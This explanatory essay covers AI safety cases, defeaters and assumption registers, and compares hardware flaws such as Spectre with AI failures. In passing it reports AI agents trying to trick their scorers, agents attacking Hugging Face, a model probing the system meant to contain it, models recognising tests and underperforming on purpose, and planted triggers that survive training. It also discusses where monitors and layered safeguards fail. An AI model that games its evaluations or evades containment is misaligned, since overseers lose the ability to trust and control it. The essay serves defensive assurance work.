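Defenders of interpretability can reply that researchers have adapted their methods to new architectures with moderate work. Looped transformers may even help them. Some of these models learn to stop after any number of loops, so researchers can convert the state after each loop into a word. In an informal experiment on Ouro, the word was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens, so researchers can focus on the few that changed. But one word per loop explains much less than a written chain of thought.

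The record of successful transfers is biased because it consists of cases in which researchers noticed that a tool had stopped working and fixed it. A tool that kept returning plausible but wrong answers would be recorded as a success. The record is therefore good evidence that the failures researchers notice are manageable, but almost no evidence of how common unnoticed failures are.

A better test would use models in which researchers have planted a known behaviour, such as deception in certain situations. They would build a probe on one version of a model and apply it unchanged to versions with a different number format, more fine-tuning, more loops or a new architecture. Since they know when each version deceives, they can count the probe's errors and check whether its output gave any warning of them. If errors rise only when the probe visibly breaks down, the reply is right and developers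 can budget for repairs. If the probe's confidence stays high as its accuracy falls, the group is right and developers would need to recheck the probe after every change.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, so a method's success in finding them would be weaker evidence than a failure. Losing interpretability would currently matter less than losing monitoring. Understanding AI notes that interpretability has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models, whereas investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack by reading the agents' reasoning text.

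## Recording assumptions and defeaters in AI safety cases

Developers need a record of which safety claims depend on which conditions so they know what to retest after a change. They can keep that record in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

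### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation that arranges claims, evidence and arguments in a tree, with the main safety claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. A claim is a statement about the system, its users or its surroundings. Evidence is data that supports a claim, such as a test result. An argument connects evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one.

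Their worked example concerns cyberattacks. One claim is that a developer will detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claims below it give a time limit for each stage, such as one day to detect the attack. These limits total seven days, so they support the main claim only if nobody waits between stages. The researchers add that condition to the tree as a side-claim, where a reviewer can question it. The evidence for the last stage is a successful test of the emergency procedure, but the researchers raise the doubt that the company might not follow the procedure under pressure.

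A specific doubt of this kind is a defeater. Suppose a company tests a model and claims that it refuses nearly all harmful requests. Three kinds of defeater could apply:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as logs in which the model often complied with harmful requests.
- An undermining defeater calls the evidence into question. For example, the AI judge that graded the test may have counted some harmful answers as refusals.
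- An undercutting defeater breaks the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, the company may have tested the 16-bit weights but serve a 4-bit copy, so the result is accurate but describes a different system.

A false assumption about a lower layer usually produces an undercutting defeater, which breaks the inference from the evidence to the claim. Spectre, for example, left seL4's confidentiality theorem intact but broke the inference from the theorem to confidentiality on real chips. Agents that trick their scorer, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026, undermine the evidence instead.

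Barrett, Fox and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method. The developer builds the argument, searches for defeaters, and then decides whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. If investigators confirm a defeater or cannot settle it, they mark the affected claim and every claim above it as unsupported.

Small doubts also add up. If a main claim needs all the parts below it, and *p*ᵢ is the confidence in part *i*, then

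confidence in the main claim ≥ 1 − the sum of all (1 − *p*ᵢ).

In the example, the three stages have illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. The doubts sum to 70%, so we can guarantee only 30% confidence in the seven-day claim, even if every side-claim is certain. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that a fragment with seven parts needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. Such numbers are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument, which is all Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using them for. Of 19 safety practitioners interviewed, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

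### What current defeater lists leave out

To help developers find defeaters, Barrett, Fox and colleagues provide a checklist of 19 questions. Four concern faulty reasoning, six concern future uncertainty, three concern completeness, and six concern biases such as overconfidence. None of them mentions hardware, serving software or the model's architecture, so a company could answer yes to all 19 without finding out what chips its model runs on. The closest is about interactions with "surrounding infrastructure", and its example is a weakness in an external cybersecurity component. Another is about unintended effects of optimising the system, and an engineer might count a shorter number format as an optimisation.

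They also used a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how likely eight defeaters in an existing cyber safety case were to hold up. The panel put seven at 62% to 73% and the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19%. The estimates varied little between runs, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because copies of one model share the same training.

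*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer example. RobotCorp, a fictional company, wants Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. The main claim is that the coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. The researchers divide this allowance equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that does not. They then split the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues a goal the company does not share, so scheming has an allowance of 1 in 40,000.

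Their table lists 18 defeaters. Eleven concern the argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme, four concern RobotCorp's controls, and three concern the structure of the case. Again, none mentions hardware, serving software or architecture. The closest is that added software, tools, memory and accumulated context might make the model better at hiding its actions than it was in tests. The researchers rate this defeater as severe and leave it open. Another defeater is that the model might recognise a test. Only one of the 18 no longer applies. The researchers conclude only that RobotCorp could decide whether to fund further work on the case, not that it can deploy the agent.

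These counts show only a limited gap in practice. Both papers deal with deliberate harm, by criminals or by the model, and the RobotCorp team leaves accidental harm, which would probably include a bit flip, to a separate safety case that it did not write.

The definition of the system leaves a more serious gap. RobotCorp defines its agent as a model version, the software around it and a set of permissions, and requires a new check when any of these changes. The definition omits the number format, the compiler and the chips, so if Google started serving the same version in a different number format, RobotCorp's rules would not require a new check.

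### A register for one claim

An assumption register is a table that lists the conditions a claim depends on and who monitors each one. Suppose a company serves a language model on rented cloud GPUs and claims that for the next three months the model will comply with at most 1% of harmful requests of the kinds it has tested. Its evidence is a test in which the model refused all 1,000 harmful requests. By the 3/*n* rule, the model's compliance rate on such requests was at most about 0.3% at the time of the test, with 95% confidence. This leaves a margin of about 0.7 percentage points for differences between the test and real use. Some differences are far larger, such as the drops in refusals that Kadadekar measured in compressed copies of models.

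Inferring the claim from the test requires at least seven assumptions. The owner in each row is responsible for that assumption, and the trigger is the observation that requires the action.

| Assumption | Owner | Monitor | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The servers hold the tested weights | Release team | Hash of the weights in GPU memory, at loading and every hour | Any mismatch | Take the server out of use, reload the weights, find the cause |
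| The number format, compiler and serving software are those of the test | Serving team | Record of every build, and fixed prompts with stored outputs | A new version or setting, or a changed output | Hold the new build until it passes the 1,000 requests, or restore the old one |
| Memory error correction is on and working | Infrastructure team | Status and error counts from each GPU | Correction off, an uncorrected error, or a jump in corrected errors | Move users to another machine and reload from a checked copy |
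| No other customer uses the same GPU | Manager of the cloud contract | The provider's allocation records | A shared card | Move to a dedicated card |
| The model keeps no memory between conversations | Product team | Automatic check of the text sent to the model | Text from an earlier conversation | Turn memory off until testers have repeated the test with a full memory |
| The model cannot tell tests from real use | Evaluation team | Weekly sample of 300 real harmful requests | Four or more compliant replies | Withdraw the claim and make a new estimate from real requests |
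| Users' harmful requests are of the tested kinds | Misuse team | Monthly sorting of real harmful requests by type | More than 5% fit no tested type | Write new tests and narrow the claim until they pass |

The sixth row's threshold is four compliant replies in a weekly sample of 300. If the model complies with 0.3% of real harmful requests, the sample contains about one compliant reply on average, and four or more would occur by chance in about 1.3% of weeks, or roughly once in a year and a half. If the true rate rose to 3%, the sample would trigger the action in about 98% of weeks. A rise to just over 1% would trigger it in only about a third of weeks, so the team would probably need a month to notice. The sample also contains only requests that the company recognises as harmful.

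Each monitor has a different weakness. The hash would miss altered code, as in GPUBreach. The stored outputs are useful only if the serving software gives reproducible results. The error counts can miss silent corruption like GPUThor's.

The sixth row is the weakest. Nobody can directly confirm that a model cannot tell tests from real use, so the row's monitor measures a consequence that matters, compliance with real requests. To reach 95% confidence overall, the company would need 99.3% confidence in each of the seven rows, and it could not honestly claim that for this one when several developers report that their models recognise tests. It would do better to use the real requests as a separate argument for the main claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for one claim might make high confidence easier to reach.

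### Rechecking the case after a change

A living safety case is one that its owners recheck before each release and whenever a monitored assumption changes. When a trigger fires, they mark the assumption and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, and take the listed action. The claims count as supported again only after somebody supplies new evidence. If the serving team installs a new compiler, the earlier 1,000 refusals no longer support the claim about the new build. Repeating the test costs a dollar at a tenth of a cent per request.

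RobotCorp's safety case includes a rule that if the company moves from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the agent loses its right to merge code into the company's products until a new check is complete. This default matters because, if the agent could keep merging code during the check, the people who wanted the upgrade would lose nothing from a delay.

OpenAI has proposed similar rules for training. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it sees obstacles to making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines contain several parts of a register:

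- Owners: several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run answer for the case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.
- Monitors: developers watch agents' actions live and track whether models recognise tests, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards.
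- Triggers and actions: developers set a level of test recognition that blocks further progress, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The Indian Express adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they would not apply to a fault in the servers that customers use. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from there to customers.

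### What suppliers would have to provide

The company in the example cannot maintain its register alone. Only the cloud provider knows which card it has assigned, whether another customer shares it, and when it will change a driver. Chip makers know about faults in their products. Their descriptions must be more specific than a product name, because two generations of Intel chips with the same named defence behaved differently in the TONTOU tests. A company that uses its model through an API also needs the developer to identify the weights, number format and software build, and to give notice before changing them.

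In some other industries, the supplier of a component provides a safety case for it, together with the conditions under which the case holds. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues cite standards for industrial electronics, road vehicles and railways that work this way, and recommend the same for AI models. Developers would state their assumptions about use, list known ways the model can fail, and identify the configuration each test result applies to. The researchers report that frontier AI developers do not currently provide such cases to customers.

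The closest document they found was Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. RobotCorp could not rely on it because it assumed Google DeepMind's internal oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. The argument also covered only harm above roughly $1 billion, as the researchers interpreted it, and had unresolved defeaters. The first problem is a familiar one with conditional guarantees, since the claim depended on an assumption that did not hold for RobotCorp.

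Suppliers can also be wrong about their own products, as Intel was about its barrier between processes and Anthropic was about its servers. The register should therefore record a supplier's statement as evidence, and the customer still needs to run its own check where one exists, such as Gao and colleagues' statistical test.

### The method applied to 2018

The seL4 team knew before 2018 that its assumption about information channels was false, but programs on seL4 were still exposed to Spectre. The team's list of assumptions had no column for triggers or actions, and it is unclear whether one would have helped.

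Under Assurance 2.0, the team would have had to mark the claim that no program can learn another's data without authority as unsupported on every real chip. The evidence would have been Ge and Heiser's measurements from September 2017. The team could have kept the narrower claim about stored values. A customer who read only the main claim would then have known that the proof did not protect a key from timing attacks.

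The assumptions register would not have closed the channel. Time protection was unfinished, and the chips had no instructions that cleared all the shared state. Users could keep secrets on a separate machine, avoid running untrusted programs beside them, or accept the risk. Knowing these options would have helped a customer with valuable secrets. But a team that expected only a small leak would probably have accepted the risk, so the entry also needed an estimate of severity and a reason to revise it.

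The method would have helped browser makers even less, because nobody had written down the assumption that failed. Yarom and Falkner's 2013 remark about speculative reads could have prompted an entry, but only if a reader had realized that attackers could cause such reads on purpose.

The Linux developers' experience is the best argument for acting on known failures, because the fix they adopted for a weaker attack also stopped Meltdown. But luck played a large part, and the seL4 team had sound reasons not to adopt the same fix at the time.

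### Unknown assumptions and ignored lists

A register contains only the assumptions its writers thought of, and completing one may make people less alert. The 2018 cases support both objections. Browser makers missed the assumption that mattered, and seL4's lead engineer set aside a timing leak he knew about.

The people who write a safety case also have an interest in its conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect developers to reason towards the result they want, and they cite experts who fear that safety cases without outside review will become a "box-checking exercise". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a case can look consistent because its authors left out awkward facts. They suggest asking whether the case holds together only because somebody has narrowed the system's boundary.

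Outside reviewers can help find assumptions that a safety case leaves out. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare them to the prosecution in a trial, whose bias offsets that of the defence. They describe an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. In the RobotCorp study, the researchers compared their case with British guidance on employees who betray their employers, and found that they had not considered whether the agent might influence staff or help an outside attacker get in. Neither of these favourable examples shows how many assumptions the reviewers missed.

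Monitoring results helps catch failures whose causes are unknown. The weekly sample of real requests would reveal a large fall in refusals whether it came from a compiler, a bit flip or a cause nobody has thought of. This works only for failures that show up in the results. It would not have caught Spectre, which leaves a program's output correct, and it might miss a model that does poor work on purpose.

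A company can also add protections that do not depend on the same assumption. RobotCorp plans physical limits on its robots, so that harmful code would not necessarily injure anyone. Layers of protection help less if they share a weakness, as did the five kinds of software protection that Spectre broke. One of the severe open defeaters in the RobotCorp table is that its controls might fail together. A register can help identify shared weaknesses, because if the same assumption appears under two layers, they are not independent.

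Automatic triggers help with lost attention because they do not rely on anyone rereading the list of assumptions. But people can still raise a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, or stop responding to alarms. An operator can check for this by deliberately breaking an assumption, such as by loading a copy of the model with one altered weight onto a server without users, and timing the response.

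Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects companies under commercial pressure to continue dangerously with "a stamp of approval". He also objects that auditors who can only block a deployment may act too late.

His argument applies more to a claim that a highly capable model will not cause a catastrophe than to a refusal rate, which a company can measure. The RobotCorp study partly supports him on such claims. The researchers expect arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe to fail soon for the most capable systems, and they know of no safety case that shows a model to be harmless in any setting because its goals are good. They instead assume that the model's goals are bad and rely on controls, but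 they have not yet gathered the evidence that those controls work. A company that relied on its model's good intentions would have to record that assumption in its register without a reliable monitor for it.

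## Where the comparison with Spectre holds and where it fails

An assumption register handles a leaking chip the same way as a chatbot that recognises when it is being tested. The table compares four cases from computer security and four from AI to show how similar they are.

| Promise | Assumption about a lower layer | Written down? | How people noticed, or could notice | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
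| Programs cannot read the kernel's memory (Meltdown) | A read that the processor refuses leaves no trace | No | Researchers timed reads from the cache | Kernel developers, and chip makers in new chips |
| Sandboxes and processes keep data apart (Spectre) | Work that the processor discards leaves no trace | No | Researchers attacked real chips | Kernel, compiler and browser developers in part, chip makers in part |
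| One seL4 partition cannot learn another's data | The hardware model includes every channel | Yes, and the team knew it was false | The team measured leaks in 2017 | Chip makers, then the kernel's developers |
| Constant-time code does not reveal its key | Chips leak only branches and addresses on the correct path | Yes, in the leakage model | Analysis tools, and attacks such as GoFetch | Library developers for Spectre, chip makers for prefetchers |
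| The system in use is still in the state that testers examined | Nothing alters the weights or an agent's memory | In part | Checksums for weights, repeated tests for memory | The operator, and memory makers for Rowhammer |
| The service behaves as it did in tests | The compiler, number format and serving software compute the tested function | Seldom | User complaints, or statistical checks of replies | The operator or API provider |
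| Test results predict behaviour in use | Tests resemble use, and the model acts alike in both | Yes, in recent system cards | Comparison with records of real use | Test designers and the developer |
| A monitor catches harmful plans | The model writes down the reasoning that matters | Yes | Planted hints that the text fails to mention | The developer, through training and design |

In both parts of the table, people had written down about half of the assumptions. The parts differ more in the last column. Those who promised isolation or secrecy needed chip makers for a full repair. By contrast, an AI developer that serves its own model can change the weights, software and tests itself, though its customers cannot. Neither the developer nor its customers can repair a GPU's memory.

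### What the comparison has to assume

A false assumption undercuts the claim that depends on it, whether the claim concerns a kernel or a chatbot. People usually want to draw stronger conclusions from Spectre: that AI failures will be as hard to see and repair, and that the same remedies will work. Those conclusions require AI systems to share five features of the 2018 cases:

1. A precise contract defines what the lower layer owes the upper one.
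2. People derived the guarantee from that contract.
3. Engineers can separate the layers and repair one without disturbing the other.
4. The attacker is outside the system.
5. Outside researchers find the flaw, and vendors have months to repair it.

### Contracts and what people derive from them

Processors have a contract, the instruction set architecture (ISA), and Spectre exposed a gap in it. *Technical Perspective* calls today's instruction sets, which don't specify timing, "Architecture 1.0" and considers two responses. Engineers could manage Spectre as society manages crime, patching each variant as it appears, or they could try to eliminate it with an "Architecture 2.0" that would let designers build chips with provable limits on what leaks. The second option makes sense only because processors already have a specification to extend.

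Neural networks have no equivalent of a processor's instruction set specification. The rules of floating-point arithmetic fix the result of each addition but not the order of a long sum, so two machines can follow the rules and produce different replies. Nobody has defined "refuses harmful requests" as a condition on weights or arithmetic. Kadadekar found a 4-bit copy of a model that refused far less often than the original, and every component could have been working as specified. The problem is therefore worse for AI than the analogy suggests, because engineers have no specification to correct. They could write one for the arithmetic alone, and Thinking Machines' reproducible routines are a step towards it.

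Among the security cases, only seL4 and constant-time cryptography had guarantees proved from a formal model. Ordinary operating systems relied on informal reasoning about page tables. AI developers mostly rely on tests, which can be run on the deployed servers without a description of the chip. This makes AI safer than the analogy suggests, at least for faults that are present during the test and affect what the testers measure.

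Tests have other assumptions, and putting a system into use can make them false, whereas a processor's instruction set doesn't change when people start using the processor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate is then at most about three per million miles, with 95% confidence. But that figure may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

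### Layers that training joins together

Hardware contracts let chip designers and programmers prove their parts separately. Kernel developers could repair Meltdown without redesigning a processor or rewriting applications.

Some AI failures also come from a layer below the model and can be fixed there. Anthropic's engineers fixed the compiler fault in 2025 without changing Claude's weights. An operator can likewise reload weights after a bit flip, or move a model to a machine with better memory.

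The comparison with Spectre does not hold for other failures, because training adapts the weights to the arithmetic around them. Reinforcement learning collapsed in Thinking Machines' experiment because of small numerical mismatches between two pieces of software. Rounding errors can also make some copies of a model refuse more often and others less. How much reasoning a model writes down depends partly on its architecture. In these cases, nobody can prove something about the weights in general and leave the lower layer to somebody else, so each combination of weights and lower layer needs its own evidence.

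Evidence about an AI system's behaviour is fairly quick to gather, at least when a short test can reveal the behaviour. This is an advantage over seL4, whose team needed years to extend its proofs to new chips.

### When the system itself looks for the gap

Spectre and Meltdown required an outside attacker, because a kernel does not search for ways to leak its own memory. A capable AI model, however, can search for weaknesses in the system meant to contain it, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

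Contributors to AI safety forums have disagreed about whether a search for high-scoring plans could exploit faults in the hardware it runs on. One argument is that a powerful search could do so without malice. A program that looks for the plan with the highest score computes scores on real chips, which have exploitable faults. If evaluating some strange plan triggered a fault that returned an enormous number, the program would choose that plan, however bad it was.

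The reply is that an ordinary search is guided only by the scores. A fault like Rowhammer depends on the hardware's recent activity as well as on the plan, so the search cannot target it unless somebody also supplies the hardware's design. The same contributor thought that hardware is fairly reliable and that accidental faults mostly crash the program. The contributor attributed at least 80% of the risk of a misaligned AI to researchers not knowing how to design an aligned one, and most of the rest to mistakes in training or code, which leaves less than 10% for everything else, including hardware.

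The percentages are guesses, but the reply is convincing about simple search programs. It is less convincing about today's agents, which can run code and whose training data may include published descriptions of these attacks. The TONTOU exploit needs only an unprivileged program on the victim's machine, and an agent with a command line can run one. So far, the published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe easier routes (weak sandboxes, open network connections and attempts to deceive a scorer), and none describes a model exploiting a processor flaw. For now, hardware attacks by models add little to the risk, but AI is worse off than the analogy suggests because the attacker could be a capable model inside the system rather than an outsider.

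### Whether security thinking transfers

A related dispute concerns the security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail. Its defenders in AI safety argue that a bridge builder has to find a design that stands up, while a security engineer has to find one that withstands *every* attack, which is harder to achieve and confirm. They also treat anomalies that seem harmless as warnings, because an attacker may be able to combine them. Spectre supports this advice, since it exploits speculative reads, which Yarom and Falkner had treated as noise.

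Sceptics answer that machine learning does not behave like software. Changing one bit of a program will often crash it, but a language model still works after engineers delete random weights or double its size. They also complain that people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so nobody loses anything by issuing one. In computer security, they say, a flaw counts only after somebody has demonstrated it. They cite a test of one feared failure, in which a hidden optimiser arises inside a network during training. It appeared in a toy system but faded in a more realistic one.

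Defenders reply that the robustness that matters is robustness to deliberate attack, which networks lack. Attackers can fool even programs that read handwritten digits, and simple strategies have beaten Go programs that play better than any human. Defenders add that current systems may seem safe only because they are too weak to do much damage.

Networks tolerate most random errors, but one well-chosen bit flip can ruin a classifier, and a few can remove a model's refusals. The experiments with bit flips and rounding therefore suggest that AI is safer against accidental errors than the comparison with Spectre implies, but not against an attacker who can choose the error.

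Asking for a demonstration helps rank problems but doesn't reliably rule them out. Someone who strictly applied the sceptics' rule after Fogh failed to read kernel memory in July 2017 would have treated Meltdown as speculation for another six months, although the vulnerable chips were already in use.

### How much warning vendors get

Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers warn vendors before they publish, has given chip makers and kernel developers time to respond. AMD and Intel had six months' notice of TONTOU. But a warning covers only one attack, not the whole class. According to *Technical Perspective*, there were three variants in January 2018 and a dozen by October.

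Outsiders can test closed AI models less thoroughly than processors. Anyone can buy a processor and test it at home, but only the developer has full access to a closed model's weights, reasoning text and servers. Researchers can still check the model's replies, as Gao and colleagues did, but much of the evidence about test awareness and unreadable reasoning comes from the companies that sell the models.

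An AI failure may also give no warning. Customers noticed Anthropic's server faults because they were already receiving bad answers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited weaknesses in real systems during the run in which they found them. But a developer can restore an earlier model on its own servers within hours, whereas many owners of vulnerable processors had slower machines until they bought new ones. Models with published weights lack this advantage because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

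### Proofs that extend down to the chip

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a family of approaches, each with three components, that would base AI safety on proofs as well as tests. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong, but argue that any safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

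They also show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

With an error rate of one in a million at each step, a run of 1,000 steps keeps 99.9% of the guarantee. With one in a thousand, it keeps only 37%. The error rate, ε, is hard to estimate. Before 2018, isolation was broken on nearly every Intel chip, but few people would have put the chance of that anywhere near 100%.

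Unlike the safety cases that don't mention chips, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues addresses hardware. They note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. One remedy they describe is a hierarchy of proofs that starts with simple sensors, memory devices and microprocessors. Each would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. More complex systems would build on these proved parts.

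This would help with Rowhammer, in which memory violates its specification, but it would not by itself have prevented Spectre, because the processors met theirs. The specification would also have to limit what timing reveals. The framework allows this, since its specifications can include hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a system, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does. Somebody would still have to think of including timing. In one of the paper's brief examples, an AI manages a data centre, and the world model includes isolation between customers. Spectre and GPUThor both break that kind of isolation, so the proof would depend on something an attacker would target.

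As a second defence in such cases, monitors would check the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trusted backup would take over if they found any. The operator could also require a new proof after a fixed period. Monitoring works for errors that show in the system's behaviour, but a Spectre attack on the server would not change that behaviour.

Critics doubt that proofs can establish much about machines in the physical world. They point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the landing computer, but the result did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. Perfect software would therefore lower the chance of failure from about 50% to 40%.

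The critics also ask how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A chip could contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a user of an online chatbot cannot see the system at all. They conclude that any such proof needs continuous physical inspection. Testing has the same problem, since the deployed system may differ from the tested one, and a proof does no more than a test to rule out such a difference.

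Proponents reply that AI may soon make proofs much easier to produce, and that a small program can check even a very long proof. For Rowhammer, they suggest modelling the electrical effect, working out which memory access patterns cause bit flips, and using AI to rewrite programs to avoid those patterns. That could work where the operator controls every program. On a shared GPU, the hardware would also have to refuse any program without a proof, and the model of the electrical effect would have to be complete. GPUThor's new pattern of activations shows how much an incomplete model could miss.

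Current practice suggests that proofs about software or a small chip are realistic, whereas a proof that a general-purpose model never causes harm is a much more distant goal. Chip designers already prove small parts of their circuits correct and rely on simulation for the whole. Proving one 64-bit division circuit correct took 7.5 hours of computing, after its designers had split the problem into parts. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR AI, supports AI-written software with proofs but argues that such software can't replace work on AI safety, partly because it could not compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a portfolio that includes tests, and they list modest early targets such as a computer with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials.

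### Ten safeguards on one layer

AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing.

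Engineers call a single event that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure. Suppose a shared lower layer breaks with probability *q* and defeats every safeguard when it does. Otherwise, *k* safeguards fail independently with probability *p* each. The chance that all of them fail is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*^*k*.

With ten safeguards, *p* = 10% and *q* = 0.1%, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1%. That is ten million times the figure for independent safeguards, and adding more safeguards on the same layer cannot lower it. Spectre was a failure of this kind because it broke an assumption shared by five kinds of software protection.

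Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques, which aim to stop AI systems from causing harm, by checking each against seven conditions that could make it fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model share five of the seven weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises dangerously from its alignment training. These findings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and their text and table disagree about whether one technique is vulnerable to deceptive models. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of training together failed to remove a planted trigger that made a model misbehave.

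A less reliable second safeguard can therefore add more protection than a more reliable one. Suppose the first safeguard fails in 10% of cases. A second that fails in 5% of cases, all among that 10%, leaves 5% unprotected, while one that fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, leaves 2%.

Dung and Mai mention faulty physical devices only in passing, and none of their seven conditions concerns hardware or serving software. Yet a model's trained refusals, a filter on its answers and a probe of its activations may all run on the same GPU. An attacker who controls that GPU's memory, as in GPUThor, could alter all of them. Accidental faults are less worrying, because a fault that corrupts every safeguard will usually also ruin the model's answers. So *q* should be the chance of a failure that disables the safeguards but leaves the service looking normal.

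An operator can lower that chance by running the filter on separate machines, with different serving software and no other customers. This does not help if the shared weakness is in the evidence that the safeguards work. If a model recognises tests, a developer may overestimate how effective its refusals, its filter and its monitor are.
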